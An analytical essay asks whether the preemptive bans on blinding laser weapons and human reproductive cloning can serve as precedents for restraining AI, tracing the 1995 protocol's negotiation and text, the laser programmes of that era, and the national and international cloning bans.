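# Banning a technology before use and rolling it back afterwards: what the blinding laser and cloning bans show about restraining AI

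## The argument that it is too late to ban AI

A preemptive ban is one that governments adopt before a technology comes into regular use. Such bans are rare. Two that have held so far are the 1995 protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the laws against cloning human beings that many countries passed after the birth of Dolly the sheep. No state has used such a laser in armed conflict, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned child.

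People who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), or some part of it, cite the bans on blinding lasers and human cloning as evidence that societies can choose not to use a technology. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a memorandum to diplomats, presented the laser protocol as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed human cloning among about a dozen valuable technologies whose progress appears to have slowed because of concern about safety or ethics. A common reply is that AI is different because it is already in use. More than a billion people use it every week, so a ban now would come after adoption. On that view, the two bans show what governments can do about a technology nobody has yet, and they are no guide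 to AI.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments banned blinding lasers and human cloning before anyone used or relied on them.
2. Those bans succeeded because they came early.
3. AI is already entrenched.
4. Societies rarely roll back entrenched technologies.
5. Restraining AI means rolling it back.

So the two bans are no precedent for restraining AI.

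Entrenchment here means that users, investments and other systems depend on a technology, so removing it would be expensive or disruptive. Deployment is the release of a system to the people or organisations meant to use it, and it comes after research, prototypes and tests. Rollback is the withdrawal of a technology, product or use that has already been deployed.

The five-step form is a reconstruction. Different authors defend different steps, and none of those discussed below states the whole argument. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015), a law professor's reply to Human Rights Watch, comes closest, though it is about autonomous weapons, not AI in general. Drawing on her own historical study and a similar one by Sean Watts, Crootof lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to work. One is that no state has yet integrated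 the weapon into its armed forces, and she held that autonomous weapons were already in use. But timing is only one of the twelve. The laser ban was also clear and narrow, and armies could instead use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. She attributes the ban's success to how many of the conditions favored it, which is a considerably weaker claim than premise 2.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a stronger claim than premise 4 in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail whenever it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, in which case an early ban would fail as surely as a late one. They write for Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades, perhaps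 centuries, to give any country a competitive edge, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. If they are right, premise 2 is false for cloning, and the cloning ban is still a poor precedent for AI, but for a different reason. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to their essay, Drago rejects this degree of determinism and argues that societies can advance some technologies ahead of others.

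Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a preemptive ban can be either easier or harder to agree on than a later one. It can be easier because states are not giving up a weapon on which their security depends and which may have advocates inside the bureaucracy. This gives premise 2 a plausible mechanism. But nobody yet knows how useful the weapon will be, and governments hesitate to give up an unknown advantage, which works against the premise.

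The conclusion as worded does not need premise 4. If the bans worked because they were early, and restraint on AI would be late, then restraint on AI lacks the feature that made the bans work. Premise 4 adds the stronger claim that late restraint will probably fail. Someone could accept that the laser and cloning bans are no precedent and still think, based on other cases, that governments can restrain AI. Premise 4 also affects the case for premise 2, because if societies withdraw entrenched technologies fairly often, timing is less likely to have decided the outcome of these two bans. Premise 5 connects the other premises to policy. If some form of restraint on AI would remove nothing that is in use, premises 3 and 4 could both be true without counting against it.

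Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* makes a related objection that a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks) would only drive research elsewhere. That objection would apply equally to a technology with no users, so it is separate from the question of whether AI has become too entrenched to ban.

### From idea to dependence

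Premise 1 is about the time before anyone "used or relied on" the technology, but use and reliance begin at different times. A technology passes through at least six stages between being an idea and being something a society depends on. The first is research suggesting that it could work, and the second is a prototype showing that it does. The third is a production contract, which commits a buyer and a manufacturer to making it in quantity. The fourth is fielding, or deployment, when it reaches the soldiers, customers or staff who are meant to use it. The fifth is use for its intended purpose, which may never happen. A weapon, for example, can sit in a depot for decades. The sixth is reliance, when people have arranged their work, their money and their other equipment around it.

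Scharre and Lamberth use a similar sequence and show that treaties apply at different stages of it. Nonproliferation agreements are meant to block access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the number of weapons, and other agreements restrict only how armies may use a weapon in wartime.

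"Before use" can mean before a technology is fielded, before it is actually used, or before people rely on it. Writers on the laser protocol have meant all three. Human Rights Watch describes a weapon still in development, on the verge of full-scale production, which places the ban before fielding. China's delegation welcomed the prohibition of an inhumane weapon "before it had actually been used", which would also fit a weapon already in the arsenals. Crootof's condition about integration into the armed forces concerns reliance, and a weapon that a few units had fired in battle might still meet it. Whether a ban counts as early or late can therefore depend on which meaning is used. Premise 2 depends mainly on reliance, since most of the difficulty of giving up a technology comes from relying on it.

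### What a ban forbids

A ban can cover a whole class of technology, one use of it, or one product. For example, an island that allows no motor vehicles has banned the class, and a town that closes its high street to traffic has banned a use. A regulator that orders one model off the road because its brakes fail has banned a product, and the owners can buy a different car.

Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI unworkable. They compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Yet states of that era did try to restrict particular weapons that industry had made possible, and some of the restrictions held, including the ban on exploding bullets.

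The laser protocol and the cloning laws each ban only part of a wider technology. Armies may still use lasers for sighting, and animal cloning continued. Human Rights Watch concludes that legitimate uses of a general class of technology need not prevent a ban on one subset. This makes premise 3 less decisive than it looks. Lasers were in wide use by 1995, so if wide use of the general technology were enough to make a ban too late, the laser protocol would have been too late as well.

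Crootof and Human Rights Watch disagree largely because they define the weapons differently. In 2015, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote that autonomous weapon systems were in use. She counted any system that could independently select and engage targets, whereas Human Rights Watch counted only those that would do so without meaningful human control. As she pointed out, there was no consensus on what separated the weapons already in service from the "fully" autonomous ones that campaigners feared. Whether a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have been preemptive depended on how they were defined.

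The same difficulty arises with a capability ceiling, a rule that permits AI up to a stated level and forbids building anything above it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes what amounts to one in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. His proposal does not call for withdrawing systems now in use. To apply premise 5 to it, one would have to show either that the ceiling would still undo something, such as investments that companies made in the expectation of better models, or that nobody can set the ceiling without also covering existing systems.

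### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea that timing governs how much control a society has over a technology predates the present debate. David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become expensive. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes a statement of the early difficulty: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a political explanation for the later difficulty, which is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct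 control.

Premises 3 and 4 correspond to the late side of the dilemma. The early side poses a problem for premise 2, because if harms are hard to foresee at the start, early bans ought to be hard to obtain. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them. The harm from blinding lasers was easier to foresee. Everyone knows what blindness is, and Crootof observes that states understood the weapon's effects well and could predict them. Human Rights Watch recounts that the International Committee of the Red Cross used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War in its campaign. The ban therefore came early and also concerned a harm that people could already see, and we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more. The difference is important for AI because campaigners for a ceiling worry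 chiefly about systems that nobody has built, and experts disagree about what those systems would do.

Collingridge wrote that late control becomes "costly and slow", not that it fails. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways round it. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, favouring technologies whose errors people can correct, and managing entrenchment. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few very large units that need specialised and capital-intensive infrastructure. On this account, entrenchment varies in degree and results partly from earlier choices. Premise 3 may well be true of AI, but it does not establish what a rollback would cost.

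### Maas's list of paths untaken

The evidence on how often societies have held back from a technology is patchy. Matthijs Maas, then working on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, began collecting cases and outlined the project in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the academic law site Verfassungsblog. In an online comment, Maas said the list had about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint, or abandonment after development.

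Delay means that a technology arrives later than it could have. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and in England people did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which never got past the planning stage, would be an example. Abandonment means that people build a technology and then give it up, as the United States did with its Vietnam-era weather-control programmes after states concluded treaties against them. Only abandonment after deployment is a rollback in the sense of premise 4.

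The list is preliminary, and Maas himself says that many of the cases need much more analysis. Some of the causes are open to dispute. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries might explain it just as well. Maas thinks that the count of 160 is, if anything, low, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and later observers tend to assume that they would never have worked. That is plausible, but the list leaves out failed attempts at restraint, so it cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

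Maas is cautious about AI as well. He argues that restraint was easier in the past where a technology's payoff was distant and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Most of the cases in his essay concern technologies that had few users or none when their backers dropped them. These cases are some evidence against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that promising technologies get built regardless, but they hardly test premise 4, which is about technologies that people already depend on.

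## What the 1995 blinding laser protocol banned, and what was already in use

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can attach separate rules on particular weapons. It is the best-known case for premise 1, that governments acted before anyone used or relied on the technology. But by October 1995, when the protocol was adopted, armies had been using lasers for about thirty years, and several governments had paid for lasers that could blind people. Whether premise 1 is true of this case depends on exactly which weapons the protocol forbids and how far their development had gone by then.

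### From Sweden's proposal to the Vienna conference

Sweden and Switzerland first asked for a ban in 1986, at an international conference of the Red Cross. Their draft resolution would have declared the use of laser weapons against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that a few states interested in such weapons opposed it and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and took part in the later negotiations. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

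The ICRC then held four meetings of experts. At the first, in June 1989, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether the weapons would blind people. The second, in 1990, covered the physics and medicine. At the third, later that year, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because governments opposed to regulation were arguing that it is better to be blinded than killed. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new protocol.

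An opportunity came when states agreed to hold a review conference on the 1980 convention. They were mainly concerned with landmines, and Sweden had to press persistently to get new protocols onto the agenda. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one.

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable blinding laser at an arms fair, and the US Army was about to order one of its own. Doswald-Beck thought these developments helped the case for a ban, although they looked discouraging, because many ministries had assumed such weapons were a long way off. Sweden's proposal failed when the weapon seemed remote and succeeded once a company was handing out sales leaflets for it, which is roughly what Collingridge's dilemma predicts. The ban came early relative to the weapons' use, but about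 twenty years after their development began.

The Pentagon changed its position that summer. It had sent three experimental lasers to Somalia in January and then reviewed its policy, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, many of them previously secret, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote in support of a ban. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September, and delegates settled the text by 5 October and adopted it on 13 October. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after the twentieth ratification.

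### What Articles 1 to 4 forbid

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The phrase came from Perry's statement, and delegates understood it differently. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The Americans explained that a weapon would be covered even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word and urged delegates to write the American reading into the text. They did so by adding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Without those words, a government might have avoided the ban by giving a weapon a second purpose.

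The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover a soldier looking through binoculars. A second sentence forbids states from transferring the weapons to anyone, whether a state or not. Austria had pressed for this, pointing out that a party to the protocol could otherwise supply the weapons to a country that had not joined and might use them.

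Article 2 covers all military lasers and requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, including training their forces. An earlier draft would have banned the use of any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected. Their soldiers regularly used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and they feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident could face a war crimes charge. Britain said it would have to restrict normal use of its lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the potential victims mattered more than the potential defendants. The compromise placed a duty on states instead of a prohibition on soldiers. Armies' reliance on ordinary lasers did not prevent a ban on blinding weapons, but it is a large part of why the protocol contains no general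 ban on blinding.

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. Negotiators added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment" in informal talks on the evening of 3 October.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured using both eyes. A person at that level cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against such a figure because the scale measures how blurred vision is, as with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish whether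 someone had violated the protocol. One also wanted it for its weapons designers.

Article 1 of the protocol forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers, and the other three articles add no further prohibition. A party may therefore lawfully develop, produce and stockpile them. The draft had included a ban on production, in square brackets to show that it was not yet agreed. Ten states wanted to keep it, but four opposed it because they said it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Negotiators also dropped an Austrian clause obliging states to consult each other about compliance, mostly for lack of time. The landmine and cluster munition treaties go considerably further than the protocol.

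### How far the weapons had come

Armies had fielded laser rangefinders by the mid-1960s, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996), an article by a Human Rights Watch consultant who attended the conference. By 1995 many tanks, helicopters, ships and aircraft carried rangefinders or laser designators, which guide missiles and bombs to a target. According to a Pentagon plan for 1996, thirty countries were involved in the military use of lasers. These devices had reached reliance, the last stage on the scale set out earlier.

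Common military lasers are also dangerous to eyes. The trade journalist Haystead (1997), in *Optical warfare*, listed the distances at which they pose a hazard. For one type of tank rangefinder, the distance was 4 miles for the naked eye and 16 miles for someone using eight-power optics. A laser is not certain to blind at its hazard distance, but these figures show why delegates found it hard to separate a weapon from a measuring instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the conference, conceded that the technical specifications of the two might differ little, and distinguished them by function. A rangefinder helps another weapon hit its target, whereas the beam of a laser weapon does the damage itself.

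American work on laser weapons began in 1975 and 1976, when the Army hired Martin Marietta and Sanders Associates to develop systems for attack helicopters. The Sanders prototype began flying in 1980, and the Army cancelled it in 1986. Another early system, for tanks and helicopters, proved too heavy. Contractors then turned to ground vehicles and portable weapons. By 1995 the United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding any system.

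Officially, these weapons were meant to disrupt gunsights, night-vision equipment and other optical devices. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explained why disrupting a device often meant blinding the person using it. The lenses in binoculars and simple gunsights concentrate the beam and pass it on to the user's eye. If the target is an electronic sensor with a screen, the beam overloads the sensor but doesn't harm the person watching the screen.

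| System | Furthest stage by October 1995 | What happened afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangefinders and target designators | Reliance | Armies kept them | Peters |
| Laser Dazzle Sight (Britain) | Deployment on warships in the early 1980s | Britain had already discontinued it | Doswald-Beck |
| Dazer (US) | Deployment with special forces, in very small numbers | Fate unclear | Human Rights Watch |
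| Laser Countermeasure System (US) | Production contract for the first fifty | The Pentagon cancelled it on 5 October 1995 | Peters |
| ZM-87 (China) | On offer to buyers | By 1996 there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn it | Doswald-Beck |
| Stingray (US) | Prototype; the Army sent two to the Gulf War | Army units tested it, but only for detecting optics | Haystead |
| Saber 203 (US) | Prototype; the Marines took it to Somalia | Developers adapted it as a dazzler | Human Rights Watch |
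| Cobra (US) | Prototype | Fate unclear | Human Rights Watch |

The Laser Countermeasure System came closest to mass production. It weighed 42 pounds and fitted onto an M-16 rifle. In a 1994 legal review, the Army acknowledged that the weapon could permanently blind a soldier using binoculars at 1,000 metres or less. The Army wanted about 2,500. On 31 August 1995, one day before Perry's announcement, it signed a $16.8 million contract with Lockheed Sanders for fifty weapons and 25 low-power training units. Human Rights Watch described the fifty as prototypes, intended for operational units and further testing, so the order was a first step towards full-scale production. Five weeks later the Pentagon ended the programme, while its delegates in Vienna were finishing the text of the protocol.

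The cancellation undid a signed contract and wrote off part of an investment, but it was not a rollback, because no soldier had yet received the weapon from the production line. Haystead reported that some of the money went into a successor, the Target Location Observation System, which uses a low-powered laser to find enemy optics by their reflections. Sanders was to build 249 of these in a programme also worth $16.8 million.

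The purpose of Norinco's ZM-87 was clearer. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among its major applications. The weapon weighed almost 73 pounds with its tripod, and the company claimed that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and dazzle people at ten. It was being marketed, which put it somewhere between a prototype and a weapon with a production contract. Doswald-Beck believed it was at the point of manufacture and sale, but she named no buyer.

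Several American weapons were sent to a war zone without entering production. The Army shipped its two Stingrays, each a 350-pound system mounted on an armoured vehicle, to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War but did not use them. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 1995 that Dazer had gone to the Gulf as well. This claim is doubtful, because its own report four months earlier mentioned only the Stingrays, as did an American general who listed the systems sent there. But the Pentagon told Congress in March 1995 that one laser for special missions could blind and was "operational in very limited quantities". Human Rights Watch identified this laser as Dazer.

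In Somalia, senior officials stopped the Marines from using the Saber 203 laser to impair people's vision, reportedly for "humane reasons". But the Air Force laboratory that developed it reported that its visible beam had deterred threats by implying that lethal force would follow. Both accounts can be true if the Marines used the beam as a warning and kept it out of people's eyes.

### Uses alleged before the ban

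Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first prohibition of a weapon before its use on the battlefield since 1868, when states banned exploding bullets. In a footnote to the same article, she named the Laser Dazzle Sight as the only blinding laser that any state had deployed. Haystead repeated reports that the Royal Navy had it in service for several years and that it might have led to the loss of three Argentine aircraft in the Falklands War of 1982. But the British defence secretary told Parliament in January 1995 that Britain had investigated temporary dazzle effects in 1983, tested one system and then discontinued the tests. The dates conflict, and neither account establishes whether the device was meant to blind permanently. If it was meant only to dazzle, Article 1 would not cover it.

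Haystead also mentioned beliefs that Vietnamese forces blinded Chinese soldiers with Soviet lasers in the 1970s, that the Soviet military used lasers in Afghanistan, and that Iraq used them against Iran, but he conceded that no documentary evidence existed. Peters described four peacetime incidents in late 1989 in which Soviet ships reportedly directed lasers at American aircraft, including one that left a crew member with an eye injury.

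The evidence for Iraq is somewhat better. The US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center judged it "highly probable" that laser eye injuries had occurred in the Iran–Iraq war, based on many reports and known purchases of lasers. In the Gulf War, an American soldier measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash from it and immediately lost vision in his left eye. Doctors found damage consistent with laser burns. But an ordinary rangefinder could have caused the injury, and nobody established whether the Iraqis intended it. If soldiers did blind each other with lasers before 1995, they may well have used equipment that the protocol allows.

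### The Parks memorandum and the problem of binoculars

A dispute over the protocol's meaning began within three weeks of its adoption. On 1 November 1995 W. Hays Parks, a law-of-war specialist in the US Army's legal office, wrote a preliminary analysis of the protocol's effect on Army programmes. He had also written the 1994 review that found the Laser Countermeasure System lawful. According to Peters, Parks now argued that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers and had not concluded that using a laser to blind an individual enemy combatant was illegal.

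Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained to Perry in April 1996 that an exception for individual blinding had no basis in the protocol or its negotiating history and would make the ban meaningless. Perry agreed. In a letter of 8 May, he wrote that both the convention and his department's policy prohibited the use of weapons designed to blind permanently, even against a single combatant. He acknowledged that the protocol left research, development and production lawful, but said the department had no intention of spending money on weapons it could not use. A later secretary could change that spending policy without breaching the treaty.

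Parks's reading fits the text poorly. Article 1 sets no threshold for the number of victims, and it would be odd to outlaw a weapon designed to blind while permitting its use on one person at a time. The exemption for lasers used against optical equipment is harder to dismiss. The European Parliament complained in November 1995 that it was a loophole. Doswald-Beck argued for reading it narrowly. In her view, if a soldier fires a laser at an electronic sensor and a bystander loses his sight, the blinding is incidental. But a laser fired at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person holding them, so the blinding is a direct result of the attack. Peters agreed. Their reading of "incidental" is the more natural one, but the words "unenhanced vision" in Article 1 count against it, because American delegates had proposed that phrase to exclude systems used against optics from the ban.

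The Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System even though the Army could have argued that it was lawful because it attacked optical devices. Human Rights Watch had even suspected that Perry's September policy was drafted to protect the weapon. Doswald-Beck took the cancellation as a sign that states were following the protocol's general intent and not its exact wording. An Army manager told Haystead that the weapon was never meant for use against people and that the public stigma of laser weapons had led to its cancellation. On either account, the Pentagon cancelled the weapon for reasons that went beyond the protocol's text, which matters for anyone who wants to use the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons or other technologies.

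### Dazzlers and the record since 1995

Three years later, Human Rights Watch (1998) credited the Pentagon with cancelling several blinding laser programmes, but warned of an "explosion" of dazzlers, lasers meant to impair sight temporarily. In a letter to Perry's successor, William Cohen, it named nine programmes of concern, some of which appeared to be modified versions of the old weapons. The list included Saber 203 and the Target Location Observation System. A year earlier, the Army's project leader had told Haystead that there were no plans to make the Target Location Observation System able to attack optics, so the two sources disagree about whether it was a dazzler.

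The distinction between dazzling and blinding is unclear because a laser's effect depends on distance. A beam that dazzles at the end of its range can destroy the retina of someone much closer. Myron Wolbarsht, an eye specialist at Duke University, told Haystead that the energy needed for temporary blindness is very close to the amount that causes permanent damage. He thought dazzling could work reliably only at night and under ideal conditions, and that an attempt in daylight would almost inevitably cause permanent blindness. Article 1, however, depends on what the designers intended, so a weapon designed to dazzle is outside the ban even if it sometimes blinds. Article 2 still obliges the state to take precautions.

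Work may also have continued elsewhere. A US intelligence report of July 1996, which Human Rights Watch obtained under freedom of information law, described Russia as the world leader in developing blinding lasers and called their global spread a real possibility. Developing such lasers would not have breached the protocol. The United States had not ratified the protocol by July 1998, though President Clinton had promised to abide by its terms.

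In its 2015 memorandum to diplomats, Human Rights Watch wrote that blinding lasers had never been produced or used in armed conflict, even by states outside the protocol. The claim about production is too strong unless it refers only to full-scale production, since Dazer existed in usable numbers and Norinco had a product to sell. The claim about use is more plausible, because victims of large-scale blinding would survive and need treatment, which would be hard to hide. But isolated cases would be much easier to miss or to explain as accidents with rangefinders, and the protocol provides no inspectors to investigate them.

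### How far "banned before use" is accurate

Premise 1 is correct if "before use" means before armies relied on the weapons. In July 1995 the US Army admitted that it had not yet developed specific tactics or doctrine for laser weapons. No army is known to have organised its units around them, and the Pentagon could cancel its most advanced model without replacing anything in the field. If "before use" means before use in battle, the premise is probably correct for weapons built to blind, with some doubt about the Falklands and the Iran–Iraq war. If it means before deployment, the premise is not quite correct, because the few Dazers and the British sight had already been deployed. Peters describes a ban before "widescale deployment", which fits the evidence best.

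Armies kept their laser rangefinders and designators after the ban, and the US Air Force continued to work on lasers that disable sensors. Premise 1 therefore holds for blinding laser weapons, but not for military lasers in general.

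## How human cloning was banned while animal cloning went on

Premise 1 is better supported for human cloning than for blinding lasers. Nobody had cloned a human being when governments responded to Dolly, and nobody is known to have done so since. But the laws cover only one use of the technique, and scientists, breeders and pet owners went on using it for other purposes. It is also unclear how much human cloning would have happened without the laws, because cloning a child was never close to safe.

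### One technique with two uses

The technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist takes an egg and removes its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA. She replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal she wants to copy, then stimulates the egg to start dividing. If this works, the resulting embryo has the same nuclear genes as that animal.

In reproductive cloning, scientists place a cloned embryo in a womb, hoping it will lead to a birth. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they keep the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and take stem cells from it. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that neither term is scientifically accurate, and that people who believe life begins at fertilisation regard both procedures as reproductive.

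Cloning for research and cloning to produce a child involve the same steps until the embryo exists. A government that wants to prevent cloned children can therefore ban making cloned human embryos, which also ends the research, or ban only putting them in a womb.

### From Dolly to the United Nations

Dolly was born in Scotland in July 1996, and her creators announced her in *Nature* in February 1997. A few countries had already legislated against human cloning. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of the law in thirty countries, lists a Spanish statute of 1988 that prohibits both kinds of human cloning and a Swedish one of 1991 that does so implicitly.

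President Clinton responded within days. On 4 March 1997 he barred the use of federal money for cloning humans and asked privately funded scientists to hold off voluntarily. The order bound federal agencies and the people they paid, but private clinics could ignore it.

In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome that calls on states not to permit reproductive cloning. The UN General Assembly later endorsed the declaration. As Langlois notes, a UNESCO declaration is by definition non-binding.

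The first binding international ban was the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). Laurance reported in the *Independent* that 19 European countries signed it in January 1998. Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. "Genetically identical" means having the same nuclear genes. This definition is needed because a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus comes from the egg, so a clone made with another woman's egg would not match the donor completely. States may not suspend the ban in an emergency, though any party can leave the protocol with about three months' notice.

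The protocol's scope is less definite than its wording suggests. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) leaves each country to define "human being" for itself. The Netherlands declared on signing that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born. The protocol also takes no position on cloning cells for medical research, although the convention it belongs to forbids creating embryos for research.

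The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. According to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), 24 had done so by November 2025. Nine others, including France, Italy and Sweden, had signed without ratifying, and Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States had not signed. France and Germany nevertheless prohibit human cloning under their own laws.

Britain had not expected to need a special law against human cloning. In 1999 ministers told the UK Parliament that they supported the protocol's principles but would not sign while they were still consulting on the parent convention. They relied on a licensing system set up in 1990, under which the regulator would refuse any application to clone a child. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 law did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, so creating them did not require a licence that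 the regulator could refuse. According to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, ministers introduced a bill on 21 November, the House of Commons completed all its stages on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December.

The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". It applied to everyone in the country and left research cloning lawful under licence. In 2008 Parliament replaced it with a broader rule that also covers embryos with altered DNA, with a possible exception for preventing mitochondrial disease.

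This episode is good evidence for the mechanism behind premise 2. Parliament was able to close a gap in the law in nineteen days because no clinic would lose business and no patient would lose treatment. It would probably not prohibit in vitro fertilisation (IVF) that quickly.

The attempt at a worldwide treaty went less well. In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone. Governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, and Singapore's delegate still described this agreement as unanimous in 2005. But some states feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning, and states that meant to allow research cloning could not accept a ban on both.

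On 8 March 2005 the Assembly settled for a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to outlaw all human cloning, but only insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The declaration settled little. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the United States, Germany and Italy voted in favour, while Britain, China, India, France, Japan and South Korea voted against, several of them because they thought the phrase "human life" could imply a total ban. India and South Korea noted that the text was not binding and said their policies on therapeutic cloning would not change. South Africa, which abstained, considered its own regulated research consistent with the declaration.

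The laser protocol left out a general ban on blinding because rangefinders were useful to armies. In the cloning negotiations, the dispute over research cloning prevented governments from agreeing on any treaty at all, although hardly anyone relied on research cloning in 2005. Governments were arguing about the moral status of embryos and about medical benefits they hoped to see later. Even when governments act before a technology is entrenched, they can fail to agree on a prohibition that they all say they want.

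UNESCO returned to the idea of a treaty in 2008. According to Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, a working group recommended a convention, withdrew the recommendation a year later and then revived it. In 2010 Germany and Brazil considered a convention premature, and a committee member asked why they had thought one timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. By 2015 there was more support for a ban, but Langlois found no practical progress towards one.

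### How many countries prohibit reproductive cloning

Counts of the countries that ban human cloning are old and hard to compare. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cites an early UNESCO tally of 21 countries with explicit bans and eight that interpret their existing laws as banning it. *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, a 2007 report from the United Nations University, put the number at over 50 and found no country that had legislated to allow it. The highest count, "some five dozen", is less than a third of UN members and comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*.

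The 2007 report argued that the ban was nonetheless becoming customary international law, which binds states because they consistently follow it and believe they are obliged to. That is plausible, since no government has defended reproductive cloning. But customary law would do little to stop a private doctor in a country with no statute against the practice.

The United States is the largest such gap among rich countries. The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a chapter on American cloning policy, describes many bills introduced in Congress after Dolly. None became law, largely because members disagreed about research cloning, as countries did at the UN. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that anyone trying to clone a person needs its permission, but that claim rests on its general powers over medical products. Some states have passed their own bans. The New Atlantis' *Appendix*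 records that Arkansas banned all human cloning in 2003 and that Arizona has done so since 2010. Russia's 2002 law was a moratorium, a halt declared to be temporary. India has relied on guidelines for researchers, and China relied on health ministry rules until 2021.

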